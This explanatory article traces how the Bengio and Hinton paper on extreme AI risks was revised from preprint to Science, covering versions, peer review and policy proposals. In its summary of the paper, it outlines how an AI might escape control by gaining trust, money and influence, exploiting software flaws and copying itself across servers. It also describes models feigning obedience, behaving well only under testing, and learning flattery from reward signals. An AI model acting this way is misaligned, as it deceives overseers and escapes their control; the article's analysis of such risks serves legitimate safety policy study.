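# From preprint to Science: how the paper on managing extreme AI risks was revised, edited and published

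## The paper and its two publications

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) is an article on AI policy by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors. The journal *Science* published it online on 20 May 2024, one day before governments met in Seoul for the second international summit on AI safety. Much of its argument had appeared seven months earlier in a six-page paper called *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Twenty-four of the same 25 people released that paper on their own website on 24 October 2023, eight days before the first summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. In both, the authors argue that companies may soon build AI systems that people cannot control, that neither the science nor the institutions for handling such systems exist yet, and that governments and companies should start preparing at once.

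The paper appeared on arXiv, a free online archive of scientists' manuscripts, on 26 October 2023, two days after the website went up. Governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Jan Brauner, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, posted a second version to arXiv on 12 November. The next public version was the *Science* article of 20 May 2024. A third arXiv version, with the new title, followed on 22 May, the closing day of the Seoul summit.

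Both releases came just before a summit, but probably for different reasons. The authors could choose when their own website went live, but the journal set the article's publication date, so they cannot have arranged the May timing alone. Their employers did make use of it. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) and the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) both linked the article to the Seoul summit.

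### Who wrote it

Bengio works at the Université de Montréal and Hinton at the University of Toronto. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, as has their co-author Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of the other authors are also senior computer scientists. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and his Berkeley colleague Dawn Song is a leading researcher in computer security. According to the affiliations on the October paper, seven authors worked in Canada, four in China, four in Britain, and the rest in the United States, Israel and Germany.

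A smaller group came from law and policy: Gillian Hadfield in Toronto, Lan Xue at Tsinghua, Qiqi Gao at the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, and Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, were famous for work outside AI. Kahneman died before the *Science* article came out, and his co-authors remembered him in its acknowledgements.

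Brauner, then at Oxford, and Sören Mindermann, then at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, are listed last and are the corresponding authors. An asterisk marks them as equal contributors, and Oxford offered them to reporters for interviews. They probably did most of the drafting and coordinating, with the better-known names placed first. Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, joined for the *Science* version and is listed sixth.

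When the October text appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, a co-author praised it in the comments for having "no participation from industry". The listed affiliations are all universities, research institutes or a think tank, but several co-authors had ties to companies. The disclosures attached to the *Science* manuscript list Shai Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Jeff Clune as an adviser to Google DeepMind. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023, and Song, Darrell and Pieter Abbeel all had companies of their own. It would be fairer to say that nobody signed on behalf of a company and that no leading AI developer contributed to the text as an institution.

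### The argument in October 2023

The authors began by describing how quickly AI had advanced. In 2019 GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later AI systems were writing software and producing photorealistic images on request. Bengio and colleagues expected this pace to continue, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development by automating programming and data collection, and partly because, they wrote, technology companies had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger.

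They based that range on the annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and later added the figures behind it to the *Science* manuscript. Alphabet held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive had said that GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, cost more than $100 million. A run a thousand times larger would therefore have cost more than $100 billion, nearly all of Alphabet's reserve. So the upper end of the range is what a company could conceivably afford, which is more than it would choose to spend.

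The authors also saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, since AI already beat people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems would outperform people in many critical fields "within this decade or the next", but they put no probability on it and conceded that nobody knew how long the missing capabilities would take to develop.

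Some of the dangers the authors listed (mass manipulation, surveillance, terrorism and automated warfare) require only that people misuse AI. But companies were also working on autonomous AI, which the authors defined as "systems that can plan, act in the world, and pursue goals". GPT-4 was not built to act on its own, yet developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and operate other software. Someone could deliberately give a more autonomous system a harmful goal. The system could also end up with one by accident, because no one knows how to reliably align AI behaviour with complex human values. The authors thought accidents more likely if developers skimped on safety testing to win a race.

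They then moved from harmful goals to loss of control, which they said could happen in two ways. In the first, an AI system resists human control. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, exploit security holes in critical software, or copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms have done for decades. In the second, people lose control without AI having to outwit anyone. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions risk losing to rivals that don't, so they hand over one important role after another. Either way, people might no longer be able to intervene, and the authors named human extinction as the worst outcome.

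The second route is easier to accept for someone who doubts that machines will scheme, because it requires only ordinary competition. But it also leaves more time to notice what is happening.

The last step was that the world was unprepared. If such systems arrived today, the authors wrote, nobody would know how to make them safe or how to test whether they were, and governments would lack the institutions to enforce safe practice even if somebody did know. They named five research problems:

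- More capable systems are better at exploiting gaps in human oversight, for instance by giving answers that are false but convincing.
- AI systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.
- Researchers cannot read a large model's inner workings and can only test it by trial and error.
- Developers often discover a model's abilities late, sometimes well after release.
- Future systems may fail in ways so far seen only in theory, such as pretending to obey.

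The authors said that better AI was unlikely to solve some of these problems automatically, and cited work on "inverse scaling", tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. This work is evidence that scale does not fix everything, but it is weaker evidence about the failures that would matter most in a system able to escape control, which nobody had yet built.

The argument also depends on timing. A reader who accepted every danger in the paper but expected several decades of warning might see no need to hurry. The authors responded by comparing AI with climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront, and wrote that decades might be too long for AI. They also anticipated the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination by algorithms, arguing that present and future risks often have similar causes and remedies.

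### What the authors asked for

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as "comparable" to spending on capabilities, although capabilities would receive up to twice as much if all the remaining money went there. They offered no calculation for the figure, and it reads more as a statement about priorities than an estimate of what the research would cost.

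The authors wanted governments to adopt several measures that would become stricter as AI systems grew more powerful. Regulators would first need to know what was being built, so the authors asked for registration of models, reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They also wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before release, to test for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers, replicating without human help, or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

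Safety standards would then depend on what a model could do. The developers and owners of frontier AI, the few most capable systems at a given time, should be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Small, predictable models and academic research should face as little bureaucracy as possible.

Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that might evade human control, and to pause development if worrying abilities appear. They should also be able to control who has access and to require security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

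Licensing drew the most familiar objection. Some developers and commentators warned that only large companies could afford to get a licence, so the rule would protect them from competition. Bengio told TIME that this was "a completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. The October text supports him on ordinary start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a young company that wants to compete at the frontier, where the objection is strongest.

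Because new laws take time, the authors asked companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. These are promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated dangerous capability is found. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model that can help a novice make a pathogen until its safeguards hold up under attack. The authors wanted the promises to be detailed and wanted outsiders to scrutinise them.

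Few of these ideas were new. TIME pointed out that they closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. The paper added the public backing of a particular group of people, including senior Chinese researchers alongside Western ones.

### Preprints, versions and peer review

The October version was a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before a journal has reviewed it or without involving a journal. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not judge whether it is correct.

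Authors can replace a paper on arXiv as often as they like. Each replacement gets a new version number and a date, and the older versions remain available, but the general link leads to the newest. A reader who looks up a citation from late 2023 through that link will therefore find the text of May 2024, which has a different title, one more author and a longer set of proposals.

A preprint may not have been peer reviewed. In peer review, a journal's editor sends the manuscript to outside experts, known as referees, who comment on its errors and weaknesses and advise whether to publish it. The authors usually revise the manuscript, and the editor then decides. This is the basic procedure at most journals, though *Science* applies its own rules to policy articles.

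Four texts survive from the passage between preprint and journal:

| Text | Date | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|
| October version | 24 October 2023 on the authors' website, 26 October on arXiv | The authors' website; arXiv, version 1; copies at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and on LessWrong |
| November version | 12 November 2023 | arXiv, version 2 |
| Accepted manuscript | Posted 22 May 2024 | arXiv, version 3; an accepted manuscript is also in Oxford's online repository |
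| Printed article | 20 May 2024 | *Science*, volume 384, pages 842 to 845; full English text with a Chinese translation on a Tsinghua University website |

The accepted manuscript is the authors' own copy of the *Science* article, without the journal's final editing and layout. It was therefore written before the printed version, although the authors posted it two days after the article came out. Its first page gives the date of publication in *Science*, so they must have changed the file at least slightly after publication. The Tsinghua page is the easiest way to read the article as *Science* printed it.

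The October version also exists in more than one wording. In the abstract of the six-page copy, Bengio and colleagues call the paper a "short commentary". In the seven-page copy at Berkeley and in the website text, they call it a "short consensus paper". The argument is the same in all three. The word "consensus" already appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), dated 24 October. The "commentary" abstract is most likely an earlier draft that stayed in circulation, but neither copy confirms this.

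It is also unclear when *Science* accepted the article. Oxford's repository record for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) labels it "Peer reviewed" and gives an acceptance date of 9 September 2023, more than six weeks before the October version appeared. That date is almost certainly a clerical error, because the accepted manuscript cites a paper that *Science* published in April 2024 and a web page that the authors consulted on 1 May.

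No referee reports on the article are known to be public, so the effects of review have to be inferred from the differences between the four texts. Some of those differences may have other causes. For example, the accepted manuscript discusses the White House's executive order on AI, which the October version does not mention. This addition need not have come from a referee, because President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, four days after the paper went up on arXiv.

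## How Science chooses, reviews and limits a policy article

*Science* published the article in its Policy Forum, a section for short pieces on science and public policy. The journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), has told authors that they may analyse what recent research means for policy or discuss science and society more generally. "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", according to its guidance, quoted by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts in *Engaging policy in science writing* (2019). These terms suited Bengio and colleagues, who had run no experiment and wanted governments to act. They write in the printed article that policies must be feasible despite "disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", which acknowledges other views without describing them.

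A Policy Forum article can have 2,000 to 3,000 words, up to 15 references, and one or two figures, according to *Science Formatting Requirements*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. Manusights took these limits from the journal's instructions in October 2026, so they may have been slightly different in 2023 and 2024. The limit on references was probably the same. The accepted manuscript has 95 references, but the numbering stops at 15 in the long passages of the printed article that a LessWrong user, Akash, quoted in *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Where a longer paper would cite a source, the printed text often has "see SM", which refers to the supplementary materials, a separate online file for references and detail that do not fit in print.

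Manusights also lists a separate format, the Policy Article, which has the same limits but presents new data or analysis. A Policy Forum article draws on work that is already public, so its referees have no new dataset or experiment to check. They can still ask whether the cited research supports the claims and whether the proposals make sense.

One limit cannot have mattered here. *Science* allows titles of up to 96 characters, and the old and new titles both have 45.

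### From submission to the final edit

Authors upload a manuscript and a cover letter in which they state the paper's main point, mention any earlier discussions with the editors, and confirm that none of the material is published or under consideration elsewhere. Some short formats at *Science* are mostly by invitation, but Manusights does not describe the Policy Forum that way. It is unclear whether Bengio and colleagues approached an editor first. They seem to have submitted more than once, because a note in the accepted manuscript gives an affiliation "at the time of the first submission".

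The editors then decide which manuscripts to consider further, and they reject most submissions quickly. According to Manusights' *Science submission guide*, the journal received 15,088 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5.3%, or about 800. The median time to a first decision was 8 days overall and 64 days for manuscripts sent to outside referees. Referees rarely report within a week, so the editors must have turned down at least half of all submissions without outside advice.

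These figures cover the whole journal and mostly describe research papers. The Policy Forum is a small part of the journal. Ruhl and colleagues counted 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015, or 44 a year, which is less than one per weekly issue.

Outside review is standard for research papers, but for policy articles it seems to be up to the editors. An answer to a question about the Policy Forum on Academia Stack Exchange, *Are comments considered publications*, quoted an older rule from *Science* that commentary "may be peer-reviewed at the Editors' discretion". The journal listed the Policy Forum under commentary at the time. Ruhl and colleagues wrote in 2019 that outside experts reviewed "many" Policy Forum articles. Manusights' 2026 guide calls Research Articles peer-reviewed but does not use the word for the Policy Forum. These sources all suggest that review is discretionary,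 though none gives the journal's exact wording for 2023 and 2024. Publication in the Policy Forum therefore does not establish that referees read an article.

For this article, the evidence of peer review is more direct. In the comments under *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a reader questioned whether Daniel Kahneman should be listed as an author, since he had died before publication. Someone who was evidently a co-author replied that Kahneman "had approved the version of the manuscript after peer-review (before editorial comments)", so the editors must have sent the manuscript to referees. Oxford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem also record the article as peer reviewed, but this is weaker evidence, because whoever fills in such a record may go by the journal's reputation.

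After review, authors send back a revised text and a separate file of supplementary materials. References in that file continue the numbering of the main article, so an author who has to cut down to 15 references can move the rest to the supplement and keep the evidence available.

The co-author's reply also shows that editing was a separate step after review. A second comment appears under *Paper in Science*, a post by JanB (2024), presumably Jan Brauner, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The commenter wrote, with the caveat "if I remember right", that the other authors had not had another round of approval for the final edits either.

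If that memory is correct, most of the 25 authors approved a text that the journal then edited further. The corresponding authors presumably dealt with the editors for the group, as is normal for a paper with so many authors. The co-author who replied about Kahneman said he had approved "all substantial content", so on this account the later edits were minor.

### The preprint rule and the gap on arXiv

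*Science* lets authors post the manuscript they submit on arXiv or a similar preprint server, but they may not post the accepted manuscript until the journal has published the article. Both rules are in Sherpa's *Default Policy* (2004), an entry in a database of publishers' sharing policies. Sherpa last reviewed the entry in August 2023, two months before the October version came out, so it is a better guide to the rules that Bengio and colleagues faced than a source written in 2026.

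Manusights also reports that while *Science* is considering a manuscript, authors may not post versions revised in response to its editors or referees. The rule is presumably meant to keep half-reviewed drafts from circulating alongside the published article.

This fits the arXiv record, where the authors posted nothing for 192 days after the November version, until *Science* had published the article. The simplest explanation is that the revised text was under review and they were not allowed to post it. They may also have preferred to wait, and the rule as Manusights reports it would still have let them post updates unrelated to the review.

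Because of the gap, anyone who looked up the paper in April 2024 found the November text, although by then the authors had a reviewed and heavily revised version that they could not share. Six months is a long time for a policy proposal to be out of date in a field moving as fast as the authors said.

Two other steps fit the standard rules less neatly, the first being the original release. According to Sherpa's entry for *Science*, authors who put a submitted manuscript online anywhere other than a preprint server should check with an editor, because the journal may treat it as already published. Bengio and colleagues had launched the October version on their own website, and TIME had covered it. The editors evidently did not see this as an obstacle. They may have regarded the new text as different enough, or the authors may have asked in advance.

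The second was posting the accepted manuscript on arXiv. According to Sherpa's entry, authors may normally post that version only on their own homepage or in an institution's repository, and may share it more widely if a funder or employer requires it. The file on arXiv carries a notice of permission from AAAS, so posting it there was probably allowed.

*Science* also has an embargo rule. Manusights reports that authors must keep submitted and accepted papers confidential and may not release them to the press or the public before publication. The October text was already public, but the rule meant that the authors could not send the revised text to reporters themselves or post it online early for the Seoul summit.

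### Dating the review

Neither the authors nor the journal has published a timeline, but the accepted manuscript's reference list gives the day the authors last visited many of the web pages it cites. Together with the two comments and the arXiv dates, these dates give a rough sequence.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Authors consult web pages for the first draft | Reference lists of the October version and the accepted manuscript |
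| 12 November 2023 | Second arXiv version | arXiv |
| 12 February 2024 | Authors consult four more web pages | Reference list of the accepted manuscript |
| Before 27 March 2024 | Peer review ends and Kahneman approves the resulting text | Co-author's comment; Kahneman died on 27 March |
| 1 May 2024 | Authors check another web page | Reference list of the accepted manuscript |
| 20 May 2024 | *Science* publishes the article online | *Science* |
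| 22 May 2024 | Third arXiv version | arXiv |

The submission date is missing, but it was probably before February. On 12 February the authors consulted pages that included Chinese rules on generative AI, a British government paper on regulation, and safety guidance from Britain's defence ministry. They were more likely responding to referees by then, having submitted late in 2023, than preparing their first submission. If they had still been preparing it, the journal would have had to send the manuscript out, collect the reports and receive a revised text within 44 days, before Kahneman died. The median wait for a first decision after review was 64 days in 2025, excluding revision. If they submitted around 12 November, a 64-day wait would have brought the first decision in mid-January.

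The four most recent papers that the authors cite came out in March and April 2024, but this is weak evidence that they were still adding material after the review had ended. Each of those papers has at least one of the article's own authors on it. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, for example, co-wrote the one that *Science* published in April. They could have cited it as forthcoming during the review and filled in the details later.

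The accepted manuscript must differ from the version Kahneman approved, because it includes a tribute to him and cites a web page that the authors checked five weeks after his death. The version he approved is not among the four public texts, so it is hard to tell which changes were made after his approval and which were made during review.

Oxford's record of the article by Bengio and colleagues gives an acceptance date of September 2023, which does not fit this timeline either. The authors were still consulting sources for the October version on 16 October, so they had not finished even the preprint in September. Science much more likely accepted the article in spring 2024, after the review and before 20 May.

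### How specific the proposals are

An author in the Policy Forum can just describe a problem or can also tell a particular institution what to do about it. Ruhl and colleagues, a law professor and two environmental researchers, read all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015 and checked whether each article's authors clearly stated a policy position, who should act, and what they should do.

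An article scored high if it passed all three tests. It scored medium if it took a position but did not specify both the actors and the actions, and low if it took no position. In one high-scoring article, economists proposed ways to reward blood donors and said what the World Health Organization should do. An article on methane leaks from natural gas systems scored medium because it proposed specific actions but did not say who should take them.

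| Score | Share of articles | References to law and policy sources | Average citations in science journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Just under 27% | More than one-third | Over 100 |
| Medium | Almost 33% | Just under 25% | 200 |
| Low | Just over 40% | 12% | Over 250 |

Nearly three-quarters of the articles failed at least one test, so a typical Policy Forum author left policymakers to work out some of the practical steps. But Ruhl and colleagues pointed out that a low-scoring article may still be valuable to policymakers, and that authors may prefer to speak to officials directly.

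On a straightforward reading, the printed article by Bengio and colleagues easily passes the first test. They want governments to regulate the most capable AI systems, with requirements that tighten automatically when a system reaches certain levels of capability. They also say who should do what. Regulators should require developers to give outside auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of development. Developers should produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Major AI companies should publish if-then commitments while the laws are being written.

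High seems a fairer score than medium, because the companies the paper addressed were few and easy to identify, and the actions are more concrete than in the methane example, where nobody in particular was responsible. A stricter reader might still give it a medium. The World Health Organization is a single body, whereas "governments" and "regulators" could mean anyone from the European Commission to a ministry in a country with no AI industry. Some of the regulators did not exist yet, since the paper also called for new institutions to oversee AI.

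The October version also scores high because its one-third spending target for companies and public funders specifies who should act and what they should do. The paper was therefore more specific than most Policy Forum articles before it reached the journal. Because the scale has only three levels, any detail added later does not change the score.

In other respects, the article differs from the high scorers. By a rough count, 17 of the 95 references in the accepted manuscript (18%) are laws, official guidance or other policy publications of the kind that Ruhl and colleagues counted. Including preprints and articles on AI regulation and auditing raises the share to about 29%, still below the average of more than one-third for high-scoring articles. Most of the 25 authors were computer scientists. Only four (16%) came from law or policy, or five (20%) counting Kahneman, whose listed affiliation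 was Princeton's school of public affairs. Even among low-scoring articles, 31% of affiliations were in law or policy.

The citation averages suggest that more specific articles are cited less. Ruhl and colleagues thought that scientists with no interest in policy might find less to use in such articles, and that citations are a poor measure of influence outside universities. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained when they accounted for a few articles with more than 1,000 citations. Lawyers rarely cited any of the articles, which averaged less than one citation each in law journals.

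The article by Bengio and colleagues does not seem to have lost citations in this way. The Hebrew University's record of it shows 232 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, more than twice the rounded average for high scorers and close to the average for low ones. The comparison is rough, because AI researchers publish a great deal and two of the most famous people in the field are listed first on the paper.

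## What the authors changed up to the accepted manuscript

Before *Science* edited the article, the authors revised it lightly in November 2023 and then heavily over the following six months, much of which it probably spent under review. The number of references, a rough measure of the scale of each revision, rose from 59 in the October version to 65 in the November version and 95 in the accepted manuscript.

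| | October version | November version | Accepted manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 59 | 65 | 95 |
| Evidence of fast progress | GPT-2 "could not reliably count to ten" | Same | Yearly growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms |
| Why AI might pursue the wrong goals | "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior" | Same | Flawed reward signals and unfamiliar situations |
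| Research problems | 5 | 6 | 9, in two groups |
| Emergency powers | "pause development" | Halt development and deployment | Halt development and deployment |
| Who has to show that a system is safe | Regulators test it before release | Companies show that their plans keep risk acceptable | Companies make a safety case |

### The October text

The October text comes from several places, but its wording varies little enough to compare with the later versions. On their website, Bengio and colleagues published the same main text as the first arXiv PDF, apart from a few commas and dashes. Some citations also differ; for the claim that governance should match the size of the risk, they cite four sources in the PDF and three on the website. None of these differences affects the argument.

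Another copy, which looks even older, has no abstract, and in it Bengio and colleagues misspell the names of two co-authors, McIlraith and Kahneman. The main text is again the same. If this copy did come first, they had settled on their argument before they wrote either abstract.

### October to November

The November version appeared 19 days after the release. That would have been very quick for a round of outside review, even if the authors had already sent the paper to *Science*, and nothing in the text suggests that one took place. The authors therefore seem to have made the three main changes on their own initiative.

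Bengio and colleagues added a research problem on bias and inclusion, which was that developers would need ways to reduce bias in AI systems and to take account of the values of the many groups the systems will affect. In October, they had mentioned algorithmic discrimination as a harm that was already happening and insisted that work on present and future harms was not "either/or". But none of their five research problems was specifically about discrimination, so a critic could fairly have asked what they proposed to do about it.

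The new references suggest how the authors thought about the problem. One is a chapter by the economist Amartya Sen on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The chapter is listed between the references on interpretability and those on risk evaluations, so it probably supports the new item. Social choice theory is best known for proofs that no method of combining preferences can meet every reasonable condition at once. Including everyone's values is therefore partly a matter of choosing which compromise to accept, even with better engineering.

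The authors also changed what governments should be able to do in an emergency. In October they wanted governments to be ready to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". In November they wanted governments to be ready to halt both development and deployment. Adding deployment matters more than the change of verb, because a government that can only stop development cannot stop a dangerous model that is already on the market. The November power, like the October one, was meant to last only "until adequate protections are ready", so "halt" is no more permanent than "pause".

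The authors may also have avoided the word "pause" because of an open letter from March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. On LessWrong, a co-author described the October paper as the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do "aside from pausing AI". Avoiding the word would have helped to distinguish the paper's proposals from the letter's, though there is no direct evidence that this was the reason.

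The third change was the most important for what came later. In October the authors wanted regulators to test advanced systems before release and set safety standards. In November they also wanted companies to show that their plans kept risk at an acceptable level. This puts the burden of proof on companies, so poor testing counts against them. If regulators had to find the danger instead, a model that nobody had tested properly could go ahead by default.

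The last entry in the November list is ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing risk in AI, which probably supports this demand. The standard dates from February 2023, so the authors could have cited it in October. They also added a paper that had come out only that month, on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. So the changes, made in less than three weeks, drew on both new research and older sources.

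### Growth rates instead of GPT-2

The accepted manuscript no longer has the opening about GPT-2 failing to count to ten. That opening showed progress vividly, but it compared one model's weaknesses with the strengths of several others and gave no rate. The authors replaced it with three annual rates: investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient.

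These figures multiply. If a developer spends three times as much on chips that deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, it gets 4.2 times as much computing. If its algorithms also become 2.5 times as efficient, the training run has about 10.5 times the effective computing of one a year earlier. This is simplified because the three trends may not continue together, and a tenfold increase in effective computing does not make a model ten times as capable. But a reader can check each figure and work out what happens if one of them falls.

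The authors kept October's claim that companies had the cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and the rates also suggest when that could happen. If spending on a single run kept tripling each year, it would be 100 times larger after a little over four years and 1,000 times larger after a little over six. The trend would reach the upper end of the range by about the end of the decade, if investors were willing to pay for it.

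The authors made the same kind of change to their claim about safety research. In October they had written that humanity was putting "far less" into safety than into making AI more powerful. In the accepted manuscript they added an estimate that only 1% to 3% of publications on AI were about safety. That supports the general point, but it's a weak guide to spending, because companies don't publish all of their work on safety or capabilities, and a paper can cost almost nothing or require millions of dollars of computing. So the estimate doesn't show how far the companies were from spending one-third of their research budgets on safety, as the authors wanted.

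### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

In October, the authors' main reason for expecting accidents was that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values". Readers from outside the field had to take this claim on trust. In the accepted manuscript, they instead explained how well-meaning developers could produce a system with unintended goals, and gave two causes.

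One problem is a flawed reward signal. During training, developers score what an AI system does, and the system changes in ways that raise its score. But the score only approximates what the developers want. For example, if people rate a chatbot's answers and tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward flattery as well as accuracy. More training can make this worse, because a more capable system is better at finding ways to raise its score without doing what the developers want.

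The other cause is that training never covers every situation a system will meet. Even when a system scores perfectly in training, developers can't tell from its behaviour which goal it has learned, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, has an example from a video game. The researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still run and jump competently, but it had learned the wrong goal.

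The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. Better scoring would deal with the chatbot's flattery but not with the coin, where the score was already correct. Varying the coin's position in training would solve that case, but developers can't use this method for features they don't think to vary.

Both causes explain why a system might have an unintended goal, but not why that would lead to loss of control. A system that runs past a coin, for example, is no danger to anyone. The authors also needed to claim that a sufficiently capable system with a bad goal would acquire resources and resist being stopped. On that point, the accepted manuscript is much closer to the October version.

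The new explanation did not depend on new research, either. The October reference list already included work on badly specified rewards and the coin paper, which David Krueger, one of the 25, co-wrote. In October, Bengio and colleagues used these papers only to support their list of research problems, under the headings of robustness and oversight. In the accepted manuscript, they made the same ideas part of their argument about risk.

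### From six research problems to nine

In the accepted manuscript the authors divided the research problems into two groups. The first group contains problems that need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- oversight and honesty
- robustness in new situations
- interpretability and transparency
- inclusive AI development, which was the November addition
- emerging challenges, meaning failures that future systems may exhibit.

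The second group is about making governance work, or limiting the damage if safety measures fail:

- evaluating dangerous capabilities
- evaluating alignment
- assessing risk in society
- resilience against misuse.

Evaluation accounted for most of the growth. In October and November it was a single item, in which the authors noted that developers often discover a model's abilities late and called for better tests. By the accepted manuscript, they had split it into three questions: what a system can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and how much harm would follow given the world's weak points. For example, a model might be able to write a computer virus but reliably refuse, or be willing but face well-defended targets.

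They were also more open about the limits of testing. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't reliably show that the ability is absent, because the model may succeed in a slightly different setting or after someone has improved it. The authors concluded that any decision relying on a model staying below a dangerous level needs a large safety margin. Inclinations are even harder to test, since an advanced system might behave well only because it is being tested. In October the authors had given this kind of pretence as one example of a failure seen only in theory. In the accepted manuscript they said that researchers had seen the failures on the list of emerging challenges only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

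Resilience was the only entirely new item. It covers ways to detect and defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats, on the assumption that some people will misuse AI despite the rules. The October plan, by contrast, relied almost entirely on preventing dangerous systems or keeping them under control.

The authors also admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time. That strengthens the case for governance and weakens any suggestion that more research money would be enough.

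### The governance proposals

The authors rewrote the governance section more thoroughly than any other part of the paper. Five of the changes affected what they asked for or how they justified it.

In the accepted manuscript, the authors gave governments more credit for what they had done. In the October preprint, after naming medicines, finance and nuclear energy, they had written that "no comparable governance frameworks are currently in place for AI". The word "comparable" made this defensible, but it was harsh even then. As TIME noted in its report on the paper, China's rules on AI chatbots had come into force in August, the European Union was working on its AI Act, and 15 leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House. The accepted manuscript credited China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with useful first steps, but explained that these fell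 short because many were voluntary, they applied only in some places, and they often left out military systems and systems still in development. In the new abstract, the authors likewise called the response inadequate "despite promising first steps".

**Rules that take effect automatically.** In October, the authors wanted safety standards to "depend on model capabilities". The later version is more specific, proposing that governments agree in advance on requirements that take effect when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. This has a political advantage, because someone who expects dangerous systems in three years and someone who expects them in thirty can support the same rule. The sceptic can accept it in the belief that the requirements will not take effect for decades.

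The weakness is that somebody has to notice when a system reaches the milestone, and the authors had just explained that tests can miss dangerous abilities. Safety margins help, but a wide margin applies strict rules to systems that may be harmless, which was the sceptic's original objection.

**Access for auditors.** The October version called for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment. The accepted manuscript goes further and calls for outside auditors to work on site from the start of a model's development, with "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. They should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it a little further). A company may have taught a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability, and brief fine-tuning can bring that ability back out.

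In its report on the October paper, IBTimes UK already listed access to AI laboratories for independent auditors among the authors' demands, but the paper's main text contains no such sentence. The most likely source is a separate policy supplement that Bengio and colleagues released with the paper. If so, they already wanted auditors inside the laboratories in October, and later moved the demand into the article itself and specified what the auditors should be able to do.

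**Safety cases.** In November, the authors had demanded that companies show their plans to be acceptably safe. They expanded this into a full proposal. A developer would have to identify hazards, explain how it would deal with them, and give evidence that the system would not cross agreed red lines. The authors pointed to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies already make such arguments. Governments would set the level of acceptable risk, employ experts to check the arguments, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false.

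This approach is appealing partly because companies know their own systems best, while governments might take years to build the same expertise. But an aircraft manufacturer can draw on decades of accident data and well-understood physics, and nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that might deceive its testers. A developer could produce a convincing document without the knowledge needed to make it true, and the government's experts would have to be good enough to spot this. The authors seem to have been aware of the problem, since they asked for much more money and talent for regulators.

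**Clearer liability.** Both versions would hold developers liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. The October version also described frontier systems as having the most "unpredictable capabilities", so a company could have argued that it had no way of foreseeing what its model did. In the accepted manuscript, the authors included harms that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. They also asked regulators to clarify how existing liability law applies, which may be quicker than passing a new law.

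### What stayed the same

The authors still wanted major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and still called this comparable to spending on capabilities. They added that governments could also use prizes and other incentives. The proposal to require licensing for exceptionally capable systems stayed, even though it had drawn the most criticism in October. The authors also kept the if-then commitments, and now suggested that regulators use the best of them as a basis for rules that apply to every company. The warning that losing control of AI could end in human extinction remained.

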